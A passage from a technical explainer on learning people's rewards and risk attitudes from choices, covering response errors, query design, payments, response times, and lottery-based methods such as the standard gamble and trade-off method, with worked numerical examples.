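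Varying r also causes problems. In a study of expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, Graham Loomes of Warwick Business School and his colleagues found that even symmetric noise with an average of zero in a model's parameters can systematically distort choice probabilities. For example, if a person's usual r favours one option but both higher and lower values favour the other, enough symmetric variation makes the person choose the second option more often. Loomes and his colleagues also warn that two groups may choose differently because their parameters fluctuate by different amounts, even if their typical values are the same.

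Adding errors to certainty equivalents means assuming that everyone misjudges options on the same scale, such as minutes. This gives β a clear meaning if the outcomes can be measured in one quantity, but it's less clear how many sure minutes should stand for a collision. It also only partly fixes the problem. Raising r always makes a sure amount more attractive relative to a gamble, but the certainty equivalents of two gambles can converge as r grows. If the sure 50 minutes is replaced with a 90% chance of 50 and a 10% chance of 10, the new plan is better than the old gamble by 17.5 sure minutes at r = 2 but by only 5.8 at r = 5, because both certainty equivalents approach the shared worst outcome of 10 minutes. With β = 0.1, the chance of choosing the safer plan falls from 85% to 64%.

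Stewart and colleagues propose a correction to prospect theory and similar models so that the unit of sensitivity no longer depends on the risk-aversion parameter. We can then legitimately compare two people's sensitivities. We still need an assumption about psychology to claim that people with equal corrected sensitivities make mistakes for the same reasons, or that they perceive differences on the corrected scale.

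### Errors that depend on the list of questions

Careless answers can also look like caution when the researcher uses no utility formula. Suppose a user with r = 0 compares the gamble, which is worth 55 minutes to them, with ten different sure savings. The researcher counts how often the user takes the sure saving and treats a high count as a sign of caution.

In one list, the sure savings run from 21 to 66 minutes in steps of five. A user who makes no mistakes takes the sure saving three times, at 56, 61 and 66. A user with the same preferences who answers at random on 40% of the queries takes it 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 times on average, and so looks cautious. In another list, the sure savings run from 46 to 91 minutes. Without mistakes, the user would take the sure saving eight times. With the same rate of random answers, the average is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8, and the user seems to enjoy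 risk.

Random answers pull the count towards half the list, so the bias depends on where the user's true switching point falls. A researcher who compared tired and rested users on only the first list could conclude that tiredness makes people cautious, or the reverse if they used only the second. Using both lists would expose the mistake. So would estimating the rate of random answers separately, because turning down a sure 66 minutes but accepting a sure 21 is evidence of carelessness that is lost in a simple count.

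### Estimating the curve without a formula for it

All the models above use a fixed formula for utility, with one or two numbers to estimate. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) estimates the whole utility curve together with the scale of the errors. Its model adds a Gumbel-distributed error with scale σ (here a number, not the logistic function) to each lottery's expected utility. The difference between two such errors has a logistic distribution, so the choice probabilities follow the usual formula with β = 1/σ.

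The answers reveal only the ratio u/σ, as Chen and Liu acknowledge. They separate the two by setting u to 0 for an outcome of nothing and 1 for the largest outcome considered, which makes σ the size of the errors relative to the whole range. They also require that the utility function never fall as outcomes improve, that it bend downwards or be straight, and that its slope stay below a limit L. They cap 1/σ at a constant c because otherwise a person whose answers all fit some utility function would appear to have an infinite β.

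Searching over all such curves sounds unmanageable, but the probability of the recorded answers depends on u only at the outcomes that appear in the lotteries. Joining those points with straight lines gives a curve that fits as well as any other. The learner then works with the values

θ(x) = u(x)/σ

at those points. For each answer, let d be the expected θ of the chosen lottery minus that of the rejected one. The learner maximises the sum of −ln(1 + e^(−d)) over all answers, subject to these conditions:

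- θ is 0 for the worst outcome and 1/σ for the best, and 1/σ lies between 0 and c.
- The slopes between neighbouring points never increase and never fall below zero.
- The steepest slope is at most L/σ.

The conditions are all linear and the problem is convex in θ and 1/σ, so a search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Dividing θ by its highest value recovers u. For example, if the fitted θ is 0, 2, 4 and 5 at savings of 0, 10, 50 and 100 minutes, then σ is 0.2 and u is 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1. The sure 50 minutes beats the gamble by 4 − ½(5 + 2) = 0.5, so the model predicts the user will choose it 62% of the time.

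Fixing the ends of the scale prevents u from shrinking everywhere at once, but curvature and errors can still be confused. Suppose u is (x/100)^(1−r), which runs from 0 to 1, and σ is 0.05. The chance of choosing the sure 50 minutes is 77% at r = 0.7 but only 67% at r = 0.9. The more curved function rises mostly below 10 minutes, so it changes little between 10 and 100. The limit on the slope restricts such curves, but someone has to choose that limit. Queries that involve the steep part of the curve would help distinguish the two users.

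The shape conditions can also cause a real preference to be mistaken for random error. Suppose a user always prefers an even chance of 100 minutes or nothing to a sure 55. Any curve that bends downwards or is straight gives the gamble an expected utility of 0.5 and the sure saving at least 0.55. No permitted curve can explain the answers, so the best fit has 1/σ = 0, which describes someone who chooses at random, even though this user chooses consistently. Chen and Liu prove that the estimate of 1/σ is zero whenever no permitted curve gives the chosen lotteries a higher total expected utility than the rejected ones. Their method still works without the requirement that the curve bend downwards, and a robot's designer would do well to drop that requirement unless there is independent reason to think the user dislikes risk.

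Chen and Liu also bound the error in the estimate. Let K be the number of answers and N the number of distinct outcomes. The queries must cover every direction in which the N − 1 unknown values of θ could vary, and λ measures how well they cover the worst-covered one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in θ at every point is at most

(2/(ω√λ)) × √[(N − 1 + 2√((N − 1) ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ))/K], where ω = 1/(2 + 2e^(2c)).

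The error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√K if the set of outcomes is fixed and λ stays above zero. The straight lines between the points add an error of at most Lc times the widest gap between neighbouring outcomes. Adding outcomes reduces this second error but gives the learner more values to estimate, so K has to grow faster than N. If the queries leave some direction uncovered, the error may never disappear.

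The bound describes how the error shrinks, but a researcher can't use it to decide how many answers to collect. Chen and Liu's simulations use c = 100, which makes 1/ω about 10^87. No feasible number of answers could offset a factor that large, although the actual error may be far smaller than the bound.

The simulated person in these tests has a smoothly curved utility for sums up to $100,000 and an error scale of σ = 10. Since utility runs only from 0 to 1, this person would choose $100,000 over nothing just 52.5% of the time and would repeat an earlier choice only about half the time. Chen and Liu cite evidence that real people repeat their risky choices about 75–85% of the time. They report that imposing more of the shape conditions improved the estimates. This is expected when the answers are nearly random and the simulated person's utility satisfies every condition, so it is little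 evidence about users who are more consistent or who like risk.

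## Which questions about sure outcomes fix shift, scale and consistency?

Chen and Liu separate utility from error by fixing the ends of the utility scale and restricting its shape. A researcher can also remove ambiguity by asking different questions, and several useful kinds involve only sure outcomes.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

A researcher can remove some of the ambiguities described earlier by choosing pairs of clips that vary features such as speed and motor noise separately, link separate groups such as kitchen and corridor clips, and include some clips in which the robot finishes early.

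*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2026) uses a standard method to choose pairs that cover every direction in which the weights could vary. For each query, the method takes the list of feature differences, x, and forms the matrix xxᵀ. It then adds up these matrices and computes the determinant of the total, which is zero if the queries leave some direction untested. For example, if two queries both have a difference of 1 in speed and 2 in noise, the total is [2, 4; 4, 8] and its determinant is 2 × 8 − 4 × 4 = 0. If the second query instead has a difference of 1 in speed and none in noise, the total is [2, 2; 2, 4] and the determinant is 4.

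The algorithm chooses which pairs to ask about, and how often to repeat each, to maximise the determinant. This is called D-optimal design. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that it also minimises the largest variance in the predicted difference between any two options. With d features, d(d + 1)/2 distinct pairs are enough, so a driving reward with seven features needs at most 28. Landolt and colleagues prove that the error in predicted differences shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K after K answers, however many options there are. These results assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the method can't correct for a feature the engineer left out.

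### How many queries are enough?

Drago and colleagues ask the same question without assuming any features. Their robot has S possible states and A possible actions, and an episode lasts H steps. Each of the SA state-action pairs can have its own reward, which can change from step to step. They call a set of queries sufficient if complete answers to it reveal as much as complete answers to every possible query. A basis is a sufficient set of the smallest possible size.

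If the learner knew β and the exact logistic probability of each answer, H(SA − 1) queries would determine the reward up to one constant per step. At each step, a chain of comparisons links the SA state-action combinations, using pairs of trajectories that differ only at that step. With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, that makes 5 × 39 = 195 queries.

People who never make mistakes reveal only an order, and finding it takes more queries. Drago and colleagues prove two lower bounds for the worst case:

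- A learner that chooses all its queries in advance needs at least HSA(SA − 1)/2, or 3,900 in the example. Two combinations that are neighbours in the person's ranking can only be put in order by comparing them directly, and the learner can't know in advance which ones are neighbours.
- A learner that chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers needs a number of order HSA log₂(SA), or roughly 1,000. Its task is the same as sorting a list, and it can skip a comparison when earlier answers already imply the result.

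Even these numbers may be too low, because sorting the combinations at each step doesn't show how people trade off one step against another. Someone may prefer a fast start to a slow one and a smooth finish to a jerky one, but those two preferences don't reveal whether they would choose a fast start with a jerky finish over a slow start with a smooth finish.

Real raters make mistakes, so the learner has to estimate each probability from repeated answers. Drago and colleagues find that the best chain compares each combination with the one closest to it in reward, where people split almost evenly. After 100 answers, the standard error in the log-odds is 0.20 if people split 50-50 and 0.46 if they split 95-5. The learner doesn't know at first which pairs are close, so Drago and colleagues' algorithm starts with every pair, asks about each in turn, and drops a pair once it can conclude with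 high probability that no near-optimal chain contains it.

An even split is best only when the options are fixed. A researcher who can make clips more or less different should make them fairly different. Suppose an extra metre of progress is worth 1, β is 1, and the learner wants to estimate that value from 1,000 answers:

| Difference between the clips | People who choose the better clip | Standard error in the value of a metre |
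|---|---|---|
| 0.5 metres | 62% | 0.13 |
| 1 metre | 73% | 0.07 |
| 2.4 metres | 92% | 0.05 |
| 6 metres | 99.8% | 0.11 |

A small difference gives precise log-odds, but the learner divides them by a small number of metres, which magnifies the error. With a large difference, people make too few mistakes for the learner to estimate the log-odds well. D-optimal design doesn't account for this second problem, because the determinant keeps growing as the feature differences grow. But the bound of Landolt and colleagues contains a factor that becomes very large when answers are nearly certain, so a researcher who uses their method should leave out pairs with an obvious answer.

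### Adding a payment

Better coverage doesn't separate the size of the reward from β. In the earlier example, a person with weights of (2, −1) and β = 1 answered every query like a person with weights of (1, −0.5) and β = 2. Both preferred clip A to clip B with log-odds of 1.

A payment can tell them apart. Suppose their rewards are in euros, and they receive €0.50 if the robot behaves as in clip B. The log-odds of choosing A become

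β(V(A) − V(B) − 0.50).

For the first person, A is better than B by €1, so the €0.50 payment lowers the log-odds from 1 to 0.5 and they choose A 62% of the time. For the second, A is better by only €0.50, so the payment cancels the difference and they choose A half the time. Dividing the fall in log-odds by the payment gives β, which is 1 for the first person and 2 for the second. Dividing the fitted product βw by β gives weights in euros. The first person would pay €2 for an extra metre, and the second would pay €1. If the battery charge for a faster route costs €1.50, the robot should take that route for the first person but not for the second.

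Landolt and colleagues outline this method in an appendix to a paper on how a planner should share out resources, for example when an electricity company asks households to run their appliances at other times. They first estimate the product of β and the weights from queries without a payment difference, then offer different payments to find β. To simplify the analysis, they make the two options identical except for the payment, so the probability of choosing the larger payment is σ(β × the difference in payment).

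That version would probably fail with real people. Almost everyone prefers more money to less when nothing else changes, so the learner would infer a very large β, even for someone who struggles to tell two clips apart. Attaching the payment to one of two different clips is safer, and Landolt and colleagues say this would also work in principle. The person then has to judge the clips as well as the money, as they do in the other queries.

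The method assumes that every extra euro is worth the same to the person. This is reasonable for small sums, but it doesn't make one person's euro comparable with another's. A wealthy user may be willing to pay more for a metre than a poor user who cares about it just as much. The method also requires the person to expect to receive the money and to treat it as part of the same decision.

Payments can also give people a reason to lie. A household paid for shifting its laundry to the night might exaggerate the inconvenience. Landolt and colleagues use the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, which pays each participant the amount by which their participation reduces everyone else's estimated costs. They prove that, with high probability, a participant can gain no more from lying than the error in the learned costs, which shrinks as the number of queries grows. They tested the mechanism in a numerical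 study of an electricity market, without human participants.

### Judging a clip against a fixed standard

A researcher can ask people to judge each clip on its own instead of paying them. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses two such judgements to determine an option's average value and how much that value varies between raters or occasions.

The model gives each option a normally distributed value with mean r and standard deviation s. The chance that someone prefers option 1 to option 2 is

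Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Adding a constant to every r, or multiplying every r and s by the same positive number, leaves this probability unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore can't show whether people feel strongly but disagree a lot, or feel half as strongly and disagree half as much.

The two anchors are thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. For robot clips, they might correspond to the questions "Is this acceptable?" and "Is this excellent?" Write z₁ and z₂ for the points on the standard normal curve that match the shares of people who say yes. Then

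s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

Suppose we set the thresholds at 0 and 1, and 84% of raters call a clip acceptable while 31% call it excellent. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is about −0.5, so the standard deviation is 1/1.5 = 0.67 and the mean is also 0.67. One threshold would fix only the shift, because we could still multiply every standard deviation and every mean's distance from the threshold by the same positive number without changing any answer.

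The thresholds also make zero meaningful, which comparisons can't do. If the lower question asks whether the clip is better than having no robot, a negative mean shows that people would rather have no robot than the one in the clip. The unit is the distance between the two thresholds, so rewording either question changes the unit.

This method relies on raters using the same two standards for every clip. If their idea of "acceptable" varies, the learner will count some of that variation as disagreement about the clip. Two thresholds are also only enough to solve for two unknowns, so a third would be needed to check whether the values follow a normal distribution.

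In a simulation in the same paper, the method recovered the means and the variances. The researchers also tested it on real preference data, which came from language models rather than robots. To produce the anchor labels, they took scores from existing reward models or from language models acting as judges, and placed the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of those scores. The learned rewards improved, but the labels didn't come from people giving threshold judgements, so this doesn't show that human raters can apply two fixed standards consistently.

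### Sliders and ties

Raters can also report the size of a preference directly, by using a slider to show how much better one clip is than the other. In the narrow corridor, a pass worth 11 and a pass worth 9 produced the same error-free choices. If someone moves the slider to 55 for a pass over waiting and to 50 for waiting over a bump, the pass must be worth more than 10, provided larger gaps always lead to higher positions.

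The order of the gaps between options can be enough, even if the learner doesn't trust the exact numbers. *ResponseRank*, by Kaufmann and colleagues, cites a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that, under suitable conditions, a person's ranking of the differences between options determines their utility up to a shift and a positive scale. The unit remains arbitrary. The learner needs no assumption about how mistakes depend on value, but raters must know how strong their preferences are and report that strength in the same way each time. Raters using a slider compare sure outcomes, so the result measures riskless value, which may not be the right quantity to average over a gamble.

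Sliders can also add little in practice. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a coarse version with MultiPref, a set of comparisons of language-model replies in which raters marked each preference as slight or clear. Using these marks raised the score on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was a better guide to preference strength and raised the score by 3 points, but it required four judgments of every pair.

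Ties can also reveal the relative value of two features. Suppose a rater calls two clips equal whenever their values differ by less than a fixed limit. If an extra metre of progress is just enough to make the rater choose, and so is spending half a second less within reach of a pedestrian, the two improvements have the same value. A learner could infer this even from a rater who never makes mistakes. But the limit has to be the same for both features, and a camera angle that hides clearance would make small improvements in it harder to notice.

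Software should distinguish indifference from doubt. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues counted "no preference" as half a vote for each clip and excluded "can't tell" answers. Kaufmann and colleagues discarded ties, though they suggest using them as signs of a small difference.

### What response times add

Response times can reveal which option someone prefers, even when we don't know the distribution of the errors in their choices. Choice frequencies alone may not, because a person's feelings can vary from moment to moment. Suppose someone chooses clip A over clip B 60 times out of 100. If A seems better by 1 on those 60 occasions and B seems better by 3 on the other 40, A's average advantage is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so they value B more on average even though they usually choose A.

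Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, prove that response times can resolve this problem, because people answer faster when the difference seems larger at that moment. In the example, the 40 choices of B would be quick and the 60 choices of A slow. Now suppose that A has at least as many choices as B among the answers given within one second, within two seconds, and so on for every cut-off. Strong momentary preferences for A must then be at least as common as equally strong ones for B, so A is at least as good on average. The learner doesn't need to know the distribution of the noise or how many seconds correspond to a given difference in value. *Time Will Tell* also shows that standard models in economics and psychology produce data that meet this condition.

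The test compares answers to the same query, so a hard-to-see pair that slows every answer doesn't invalidate it. But it requires many answers to that query, from one person or from people with similar preferences and speeds. Asking someone the same query repeatedly may not work if they remember their earlier choice, as Davidson and Marschak's participants did. The basic result concerns only which option is better, but stronger results hold if the noise is symmetric or follows a single error curve.

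ResponseRank, the method developed by Kaufmann and colleagues, is designed for data in which most queries appear only once. It groups the comparisons, usually by rater, and sorts each group from the fastest answer to the slowest. It then fits a reward under which faster answers correspond to larger gaps. Write s for the reward of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. The model fills the ranking from the top, and the chance that a comparison comes next is

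eˢ / (the sum of eˢ over all the entries not yet ranked).

Every ranking ends with a dummy entry whose s is 0, so the model also learns that the chosen option should have the higher reward. If a group contains a single comparison, the formula becomes eˢ/(eˢ + 1), the ordinary logistic choice model.

If the logistic model holds with a constant β, unlimited ordinary comparisons reveal every gap up to a common scale, so response times can only reduce the number of answers the learner needs. In simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues, ResponseRank matched the ordinary method with 61–83% of the data, and much of its advantage disappeared when they shuffled the response times. Response times could reveal something new if β varied between queries, but the learner would still have to tell a hard query from a small gap in value.

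Response times didn't help with the real MultiPref data. ResponseRank scored 47.2% on the benchmark with them, against 47.7% with random rankings and 52.6% for the ordinary method. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the raters' other tasks, such as writing justifications, obscured the signal. Response times were closely related to text length and hardly at all to how far raters agreed. Robot clips of equal length might give cleaner times, but ResponseRank's robot experiments used simulated preferences and took each preference's strength directly from the true rewards.

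### Letting the robot choose its questions

A robot can use the answers it already has to choose its next query. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a leading approach, to which Erdem Bıyık and colleagues contributed, that selects the query with the highest expected information gain. To calculate this gain, the robot takes its uncertainty about the person's answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the true reward were known.

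Suppose two candidate rewards are equally likely. In one query, the first predicts that the person will choose clip A 90% of the time, and the second predicts 10%. The learner has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. If it knew the true reward, 0.47 bits would remain, so the expected information gain about the reward is 0.53 bits. In another query, both candidates predict that the person will choose each clip 50% of the time. The learner is just as uncertain about the answer, but the gain is zero because either answer would leave the two candidates equally likely.

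The second query shows why active selection can't remove an ambiguity that the choice model leaves in place. If two rewards assign the same probability to each answer for every available query, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of both rewards by the same number after every answer, so the odds between them never change, whichever queries the robot chooses. Habibian and colleagues fix the length of the weights at 1, so their robot never tries to learn the size of the reward, and any confidence it reports is only about the direction of the weights.

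In the payment example, where the two people have weights of (2, −1) and (1, −0.5), every query without a payment has an information gain of exactly zero. If the robot considers both sets of weights equally likely, adding €0.50 to clip B raises the gain to about 0.01 bits, and adding €2 raises it to about 0.07 bits. Active selection can find the better payment, but only if someone has included payments in the list of possible queries.

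Questions chosen to be informative can also confuse people. Habibian and colleagues describe a robot that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative query might compare a trajectory that carries the dishes low and stacks them correctly with one that carries them high and doesn't stack them. A person watching would think the robot hadn't learned where the dishes go. They propose balancing information gain against how well a query reveals what the robot has learned. In their simulations and user studies, robots that balanced the two learned as quickly as robots that chose queries only for information gain.

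This could affect accuracy as well as trust, because people may answer differently depending on what they think the robot needs to learn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that raters often change their judgements when they believe their answers will train a system.

### Changing how people answer

All these methods assume some rule by which people turn their values into answers. Researchers usually try to find a model that fits people's behaviour, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead encouraged people to follow a model.

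Participants learned the rewards in a simulated delivery task, where each move lost 1 point, a coin earned 1 and reaching the goal earned 50. They then compared clips. The researchers tried to make some participants judge by return and others by regret, the shortfall from the best available decisions. They displayed the relevant number next to each clip, trained people to calculate it, or changed only the wording of the question. In one version, the road had tunnels that led to random places, so a good decision could turn out badly. In that version, they also tested a third rule, change in expected return, which adds the return during a clip to any increase in the robot's expected future return by the end of it.

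| What the researchers changed | Intended rule | Participants (changed / control) | Did answers move towards the rule? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number | Return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Displayed the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people | Return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, it was worse |
| Trained people | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
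| Trained people, then used a new task | Return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people, then used a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Return | 9 / 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Reworded the question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Reworded the question, random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

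The researchers based the last column on learning curves, without a statistical test, and most of the groups were small. The table is therefore more useful as evidence that interfaces can influence answers than as a guide to which interface to use.

Displaying the number had a clear effect, but it isn't practical because the researchers must already know the reward. Training worked well within one task but no longer changed people's answers when they had to apply regret to a new task, perhaps because calculating regret was tiring. The control group also already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement. Rewording the question is much easier. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people slightly but significantly towards judging by return.

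In one case, training people to follow the return model succeeded but made the learned reward worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the return model's identifiability problems. Their clips had equal lengths and their task could end early, and under these conditions a constant added to every step goes undetected. Teaching people to answer exactly as the model assumes can't recover that constant, because the answers contain no information about it.

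Asking more than one kind of question might reveal more about the reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of answers under different rules and combining them. For a lottery ticket, they note that judging by return shows that winning is better than losing, while judging by regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. In the narrow corridor, a researcher could ask which of two clips had the better outcome, and then which showed the better decision. The first answer would show that a pass is better than a bump, and the second whether the robot should have taken the risk.

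## Which questions about uncertain outcomes separate value from risk attitude?

To find out whether a robot should take the risk in the narrow corridor, a researcher can offer the person that risk and vary the odds. The person chooses between waiting, worth 0, and going ahead, which has a chance p of a quick pass, worth r, and otherwise leads to a bump, worth −10. The researcher adjusts p until the person has no preference, as in the earlier example of a sure saving of 4 minutes. Decision analysts call this the standard gamble. Under expected utility, the person is indifferent when

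pr − 10(1 − p) = 0, or p = 10/(10 + r).

This gives a threshold of 0.476 if r is 11 and 0.526 if r is 9. At an even chance, the person goes ahead if r is 11 and waits if it is 9, so one query at those odds distinguishes the two rewards. Error-free answers about sure outcomes cannot distinguish them.

Lotteries are most useful when people are consistent. With β = 1, a person with r = 11 goes ahead 62% of the time at an even chance, and about 65 answers are enough for the difference from an even split to reach twice its standard error. With β = 0.1, they go ahead only 51% of the time, and the researcher needs about 6,400 answers. Inferring r from mistakes about sure outcomes works better when people are less consistent, since consistent people make too few mistakes to measure.

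The method is harder to use when one outcome is far worse than the others. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a quick pass is good, the person is indifferent at p = 0.999. If it is 2,000 times as bad, the indifference point is 0.9995. A learner would have to detect that difference from the person's responses to probabilities close to 1.

With more than three outcomes, the choice of lotteries also matters. Expected utility is a weighted sum in which the probabilities act as features and the utilities as weights, so the comparisons must again cover every direction. If brushing a sleeve is always exactly twice as likely as a bump, the answers can reveal only the sum of twice the brush's utility and the bump's utility, not each utility separately. Chen and Liu suggest using the conditions behind their error bounds to design efficient lotteries.

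### How weighting biases the standard gamble

The calculation above assumes that the person uses the probability p without distorting it. Suppose instead that they weight probabilities by Prelec's function with an exponent of 0.61, which turns an even chance into a weight of 0.45. Cumulative prospect theory gives that weight to the better outcome if the person sees both as gains, and to the worse one if they see both as losses. The other outcome gets a weight of 0.55.

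Someone who sees the outcomes as gains and values a pass at 11 is then indifferent at p = 0.54, and an expected-utility learner concludes that a pass is worth 8.5. Someone who sees them as losses and values a pass at 9 is indifferent at p = 0.46, and the learner concludes that it is worth 11.6. In both cases the learner is wrong about whether r is above 10. If the person instead treats waiting as neutral, a pass is a gain and a bump is a loss. The two then get equal weight at an even chance, and the learner gets the right answer, as long as the same weighting function applies to gains and losses.

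### Making the weights cancel

A researcher can avoid the problem by asking questions in which the weight cancels out. One way to do this is the trade-off method, which Wakker and Deneffe describe in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*. The method needs an outcome that varies by degrees, such as minutes saved.

Suppose a lift may or may not be working when the delivery robot arrives. The user compares two plans:

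- Plan A saves x minutes if the lift works and none if it doesn't.
- Plan B saves 4 minutes if the lift works and 1 if it doesn't.

The researcher adjusts x until the user is indifferent, say at 9 minutes. The researcher then replaces the 4 in Plan B with 9, keeps everything else the same, and finds the new indifference point, say 16 minutes.

Write w for the weight that the user gives to the lift working. The two indifferences mean that

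w u(9) + (1 − w) u(0) = w u(4) + (1 − w) u(1)

w u(16) + (1 − w) u(0) = w u(9) + (1 − w) u(1).

Rearranging both gives

w[u(9) − u(4)] = (1 − w)[u(1) − u(0)] = w[u(16) − u(9)].

Dividing by w gives u(9) − u(4) = u(16) − u(9), so the steps from 4 to 9 and from 9 to 16 change utility by the same amount. More questions of the same kind extend this sequence of equal steps.

These answers fit a user whose utility is the square root of minutes and who gives the lift a weight of one half. If that user's weight were 0.45, the sequence would be 4, 10.4 and 19.8. The steps would still be equal in utility because the square roots of those numbers are evenly spaced. The researcher doesn't need to know the weight, or even the probability that the lift works. This is useful in robotics, where often nobody knows how likely a pedestrian is to step left.

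The method does need w to stay the same from one question to the next. Under cumulative prospect theory, a weight depends on whether its outcome is the better or worse of the two, so the outcomes must keep the same rank in every question. In the example, every saving with a working lift is larger than the 0 or 1 minute saved without one. If Plan B had saved nothing with a working lift and 1 minute otherwise, the working lift would have led to the worse outcome, and that outcome's weight would have been 0.55 instead of 0.45.

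The outcomes in the sequence must also be all gains or all losses, so if the person treats waiting as neutral, a quick pass (a gain) and a bump (a loss) can't be in the same sequence. In *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion*, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues extend the method to measure loss aversion as well as utility, without assuming a formula for either.

Another drawback is that each answer goes into the next question. If the user says 10 when 9 would have been right, every later point in the sequence is too high by the same amount of utility. When mistakes are independent, the typical error after four answers is twice as large as after one. Researchers can check a sequence by repeating it with different outcomes for the broken lift, since the same points should come out evenly spaced.

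Wakker and Deneffe tested the method on 54 people, who imagined having one of two diseases and chose between operations that would give them different numbers of years to live. They excluded nine people for unusable answers, which they blamed partly on the chained questions. Four more dropped out because no lifespan was long enough to make them indifferent at the end. For the remaining 41, the average sequence was 6, 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The steps grow, so later years add less utility than earlier ones.

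Twenty participants then answered standard gamble questions using the two ends of their own sequences as the gamble's outcomes. If expected utility were correct, the three intermediate points would have utilities of ¼, ½ and ¾, and the participants would be indifferent at those probabilities. Another group of 35 did the same with money.

| Utility of the sure outcome | Expected utility predicts | Prelec's function (0.61) predicts | Average for years of life | Average for money |
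|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| ½ | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| ¾ | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The participants demanded much better odds than expected utility predicts. Overweighting small probabilities cannot explain the top row, because it should have made them accept worse odds. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that having to write down a probability makes people pay more attention to probabilities and so dislike the gamble more. If so, a robot that asks only for choices and adjusts p itself might avoid some of the bias. Fatigue or practice could also have contributed, because the standard gambles always came last.

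A learner that relied on the standard gambles would conclude that additional years of life lose value much faster than additional money does. The trade-off sequences showed similar utility curvature for both, with no significant difference. On this evidence, much of the extra caution about years of life came from how people handled risk, and a learner that attributed it to utility would carry the mistake into new tasks.

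### Measuring the weights

Once the researcher knows the utilities, they can find the probability weights by asking questions with fixed prizes and varying probabilities. In the original sequence of 4, 9 and 16 minutes, the utility of saving 9 minutes is halfway between the utilities of the other two. The user now chooses between a sure 9 minutes and a gamble that saves 16 minutes with probability p and 4 otherwise. The value of p at which the user is indifferent has a weight of ½. For someone with Prelec's function and an exponent of 0.61, this p would be 0.58.

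For rare events, it is easier to fix the probability and vary the sure saving. If the sequence continues to 25 minutes, the researcher can ask which sure saving is as good as a 5% chance of saving 25 minutes and a 95% chance of saving 4. Under expected utility, a user with square-root utility would say 4.6 minutes. With Prelec's function, the same user would say 5.9, because they give the 5% chance a weight of 0.14. The researcher needs closely spaced points in the sequence to tell these two answers apart.

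Probability weights measured on gains may not apply to losses. Tversky and Kahneman estimated different weighting exponents for the two, so a robot that has to account for the risk of a bump should measure the weights using questions about unwelcome outcomes.

### Why lotteries alone can't isolate riskless value

The trade-off method measures the utility that governs a person's choices between lotteries. If this utility combines riskless value with an attitude to risk, as in u = g(v), the method measures only the combination. Readings A, B and C of the delivery robot's user all predict the same sequence of 4, 9 and 16 minutes.

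A question without risk can tell the three readings apart: which is the bigger improvement, going from 4 to 9 minutes saved or from 9 to 16? Under reading A, where riskless value is the square root of minutes, the improvements are equal. Under reading B, where every minute is worth the same, going from 9 to 16 is bigger. Under reading C, where value falls off faster than the square root, going from 4 to 9 is bigger. The user has to compare the sizes of two improvements, and no choice between lotteries can replace that judgement.

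Wakker and Deneffe think their method might connect the two kinds of scale. To answer a trade-off question, a user works out how much more they would need with a working lift to make up for a loss without one, which feels like weighing one improvement against another. If people do compare riskless values when they answer, the trade-off utility also measures riskless value, and all their remaining caution comes from the weights. The direct question about improvements tests this. Calling the two steps equal supports the idea, while consistently preferring the step from 9 to 16 is evidence against it.

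### Learning from decisions under uncertainty

People also face lotteries in ordinary life, and a learner can observe their choices. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies someone who repeatedly makes a yes-or-no decision without knowing which answer is correct, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack.

In the corridor, the person decides whether to go ahead, which is correct if the way turns out to be clear. Laidlaw and Russell show that the person's preferences affect these decisions only through one number, the relative loss c from wrongly going ahead. A person who minimises expected loss goes ahead whenever the probability q that the way is clear is at least c. With the corridor's values, c is 10/(10 + r), which is also the probability at which the person would be indifferent in a standard gamble.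 Each observed decision is therefore a standard gamble with its probability set by circumstances, and the learner looks for the value of q at which the person switches.

Their Theorem 4.2 gives the number of decisions the learner needs. Suppose that q falls within ε above c with probability at least p_c × ε, and within ε below c with at least the same probability. Then any estimate that fits all the observed decisions is within ε of the true c, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of decisions is at least

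ln(2/δ)/(p_c ε).

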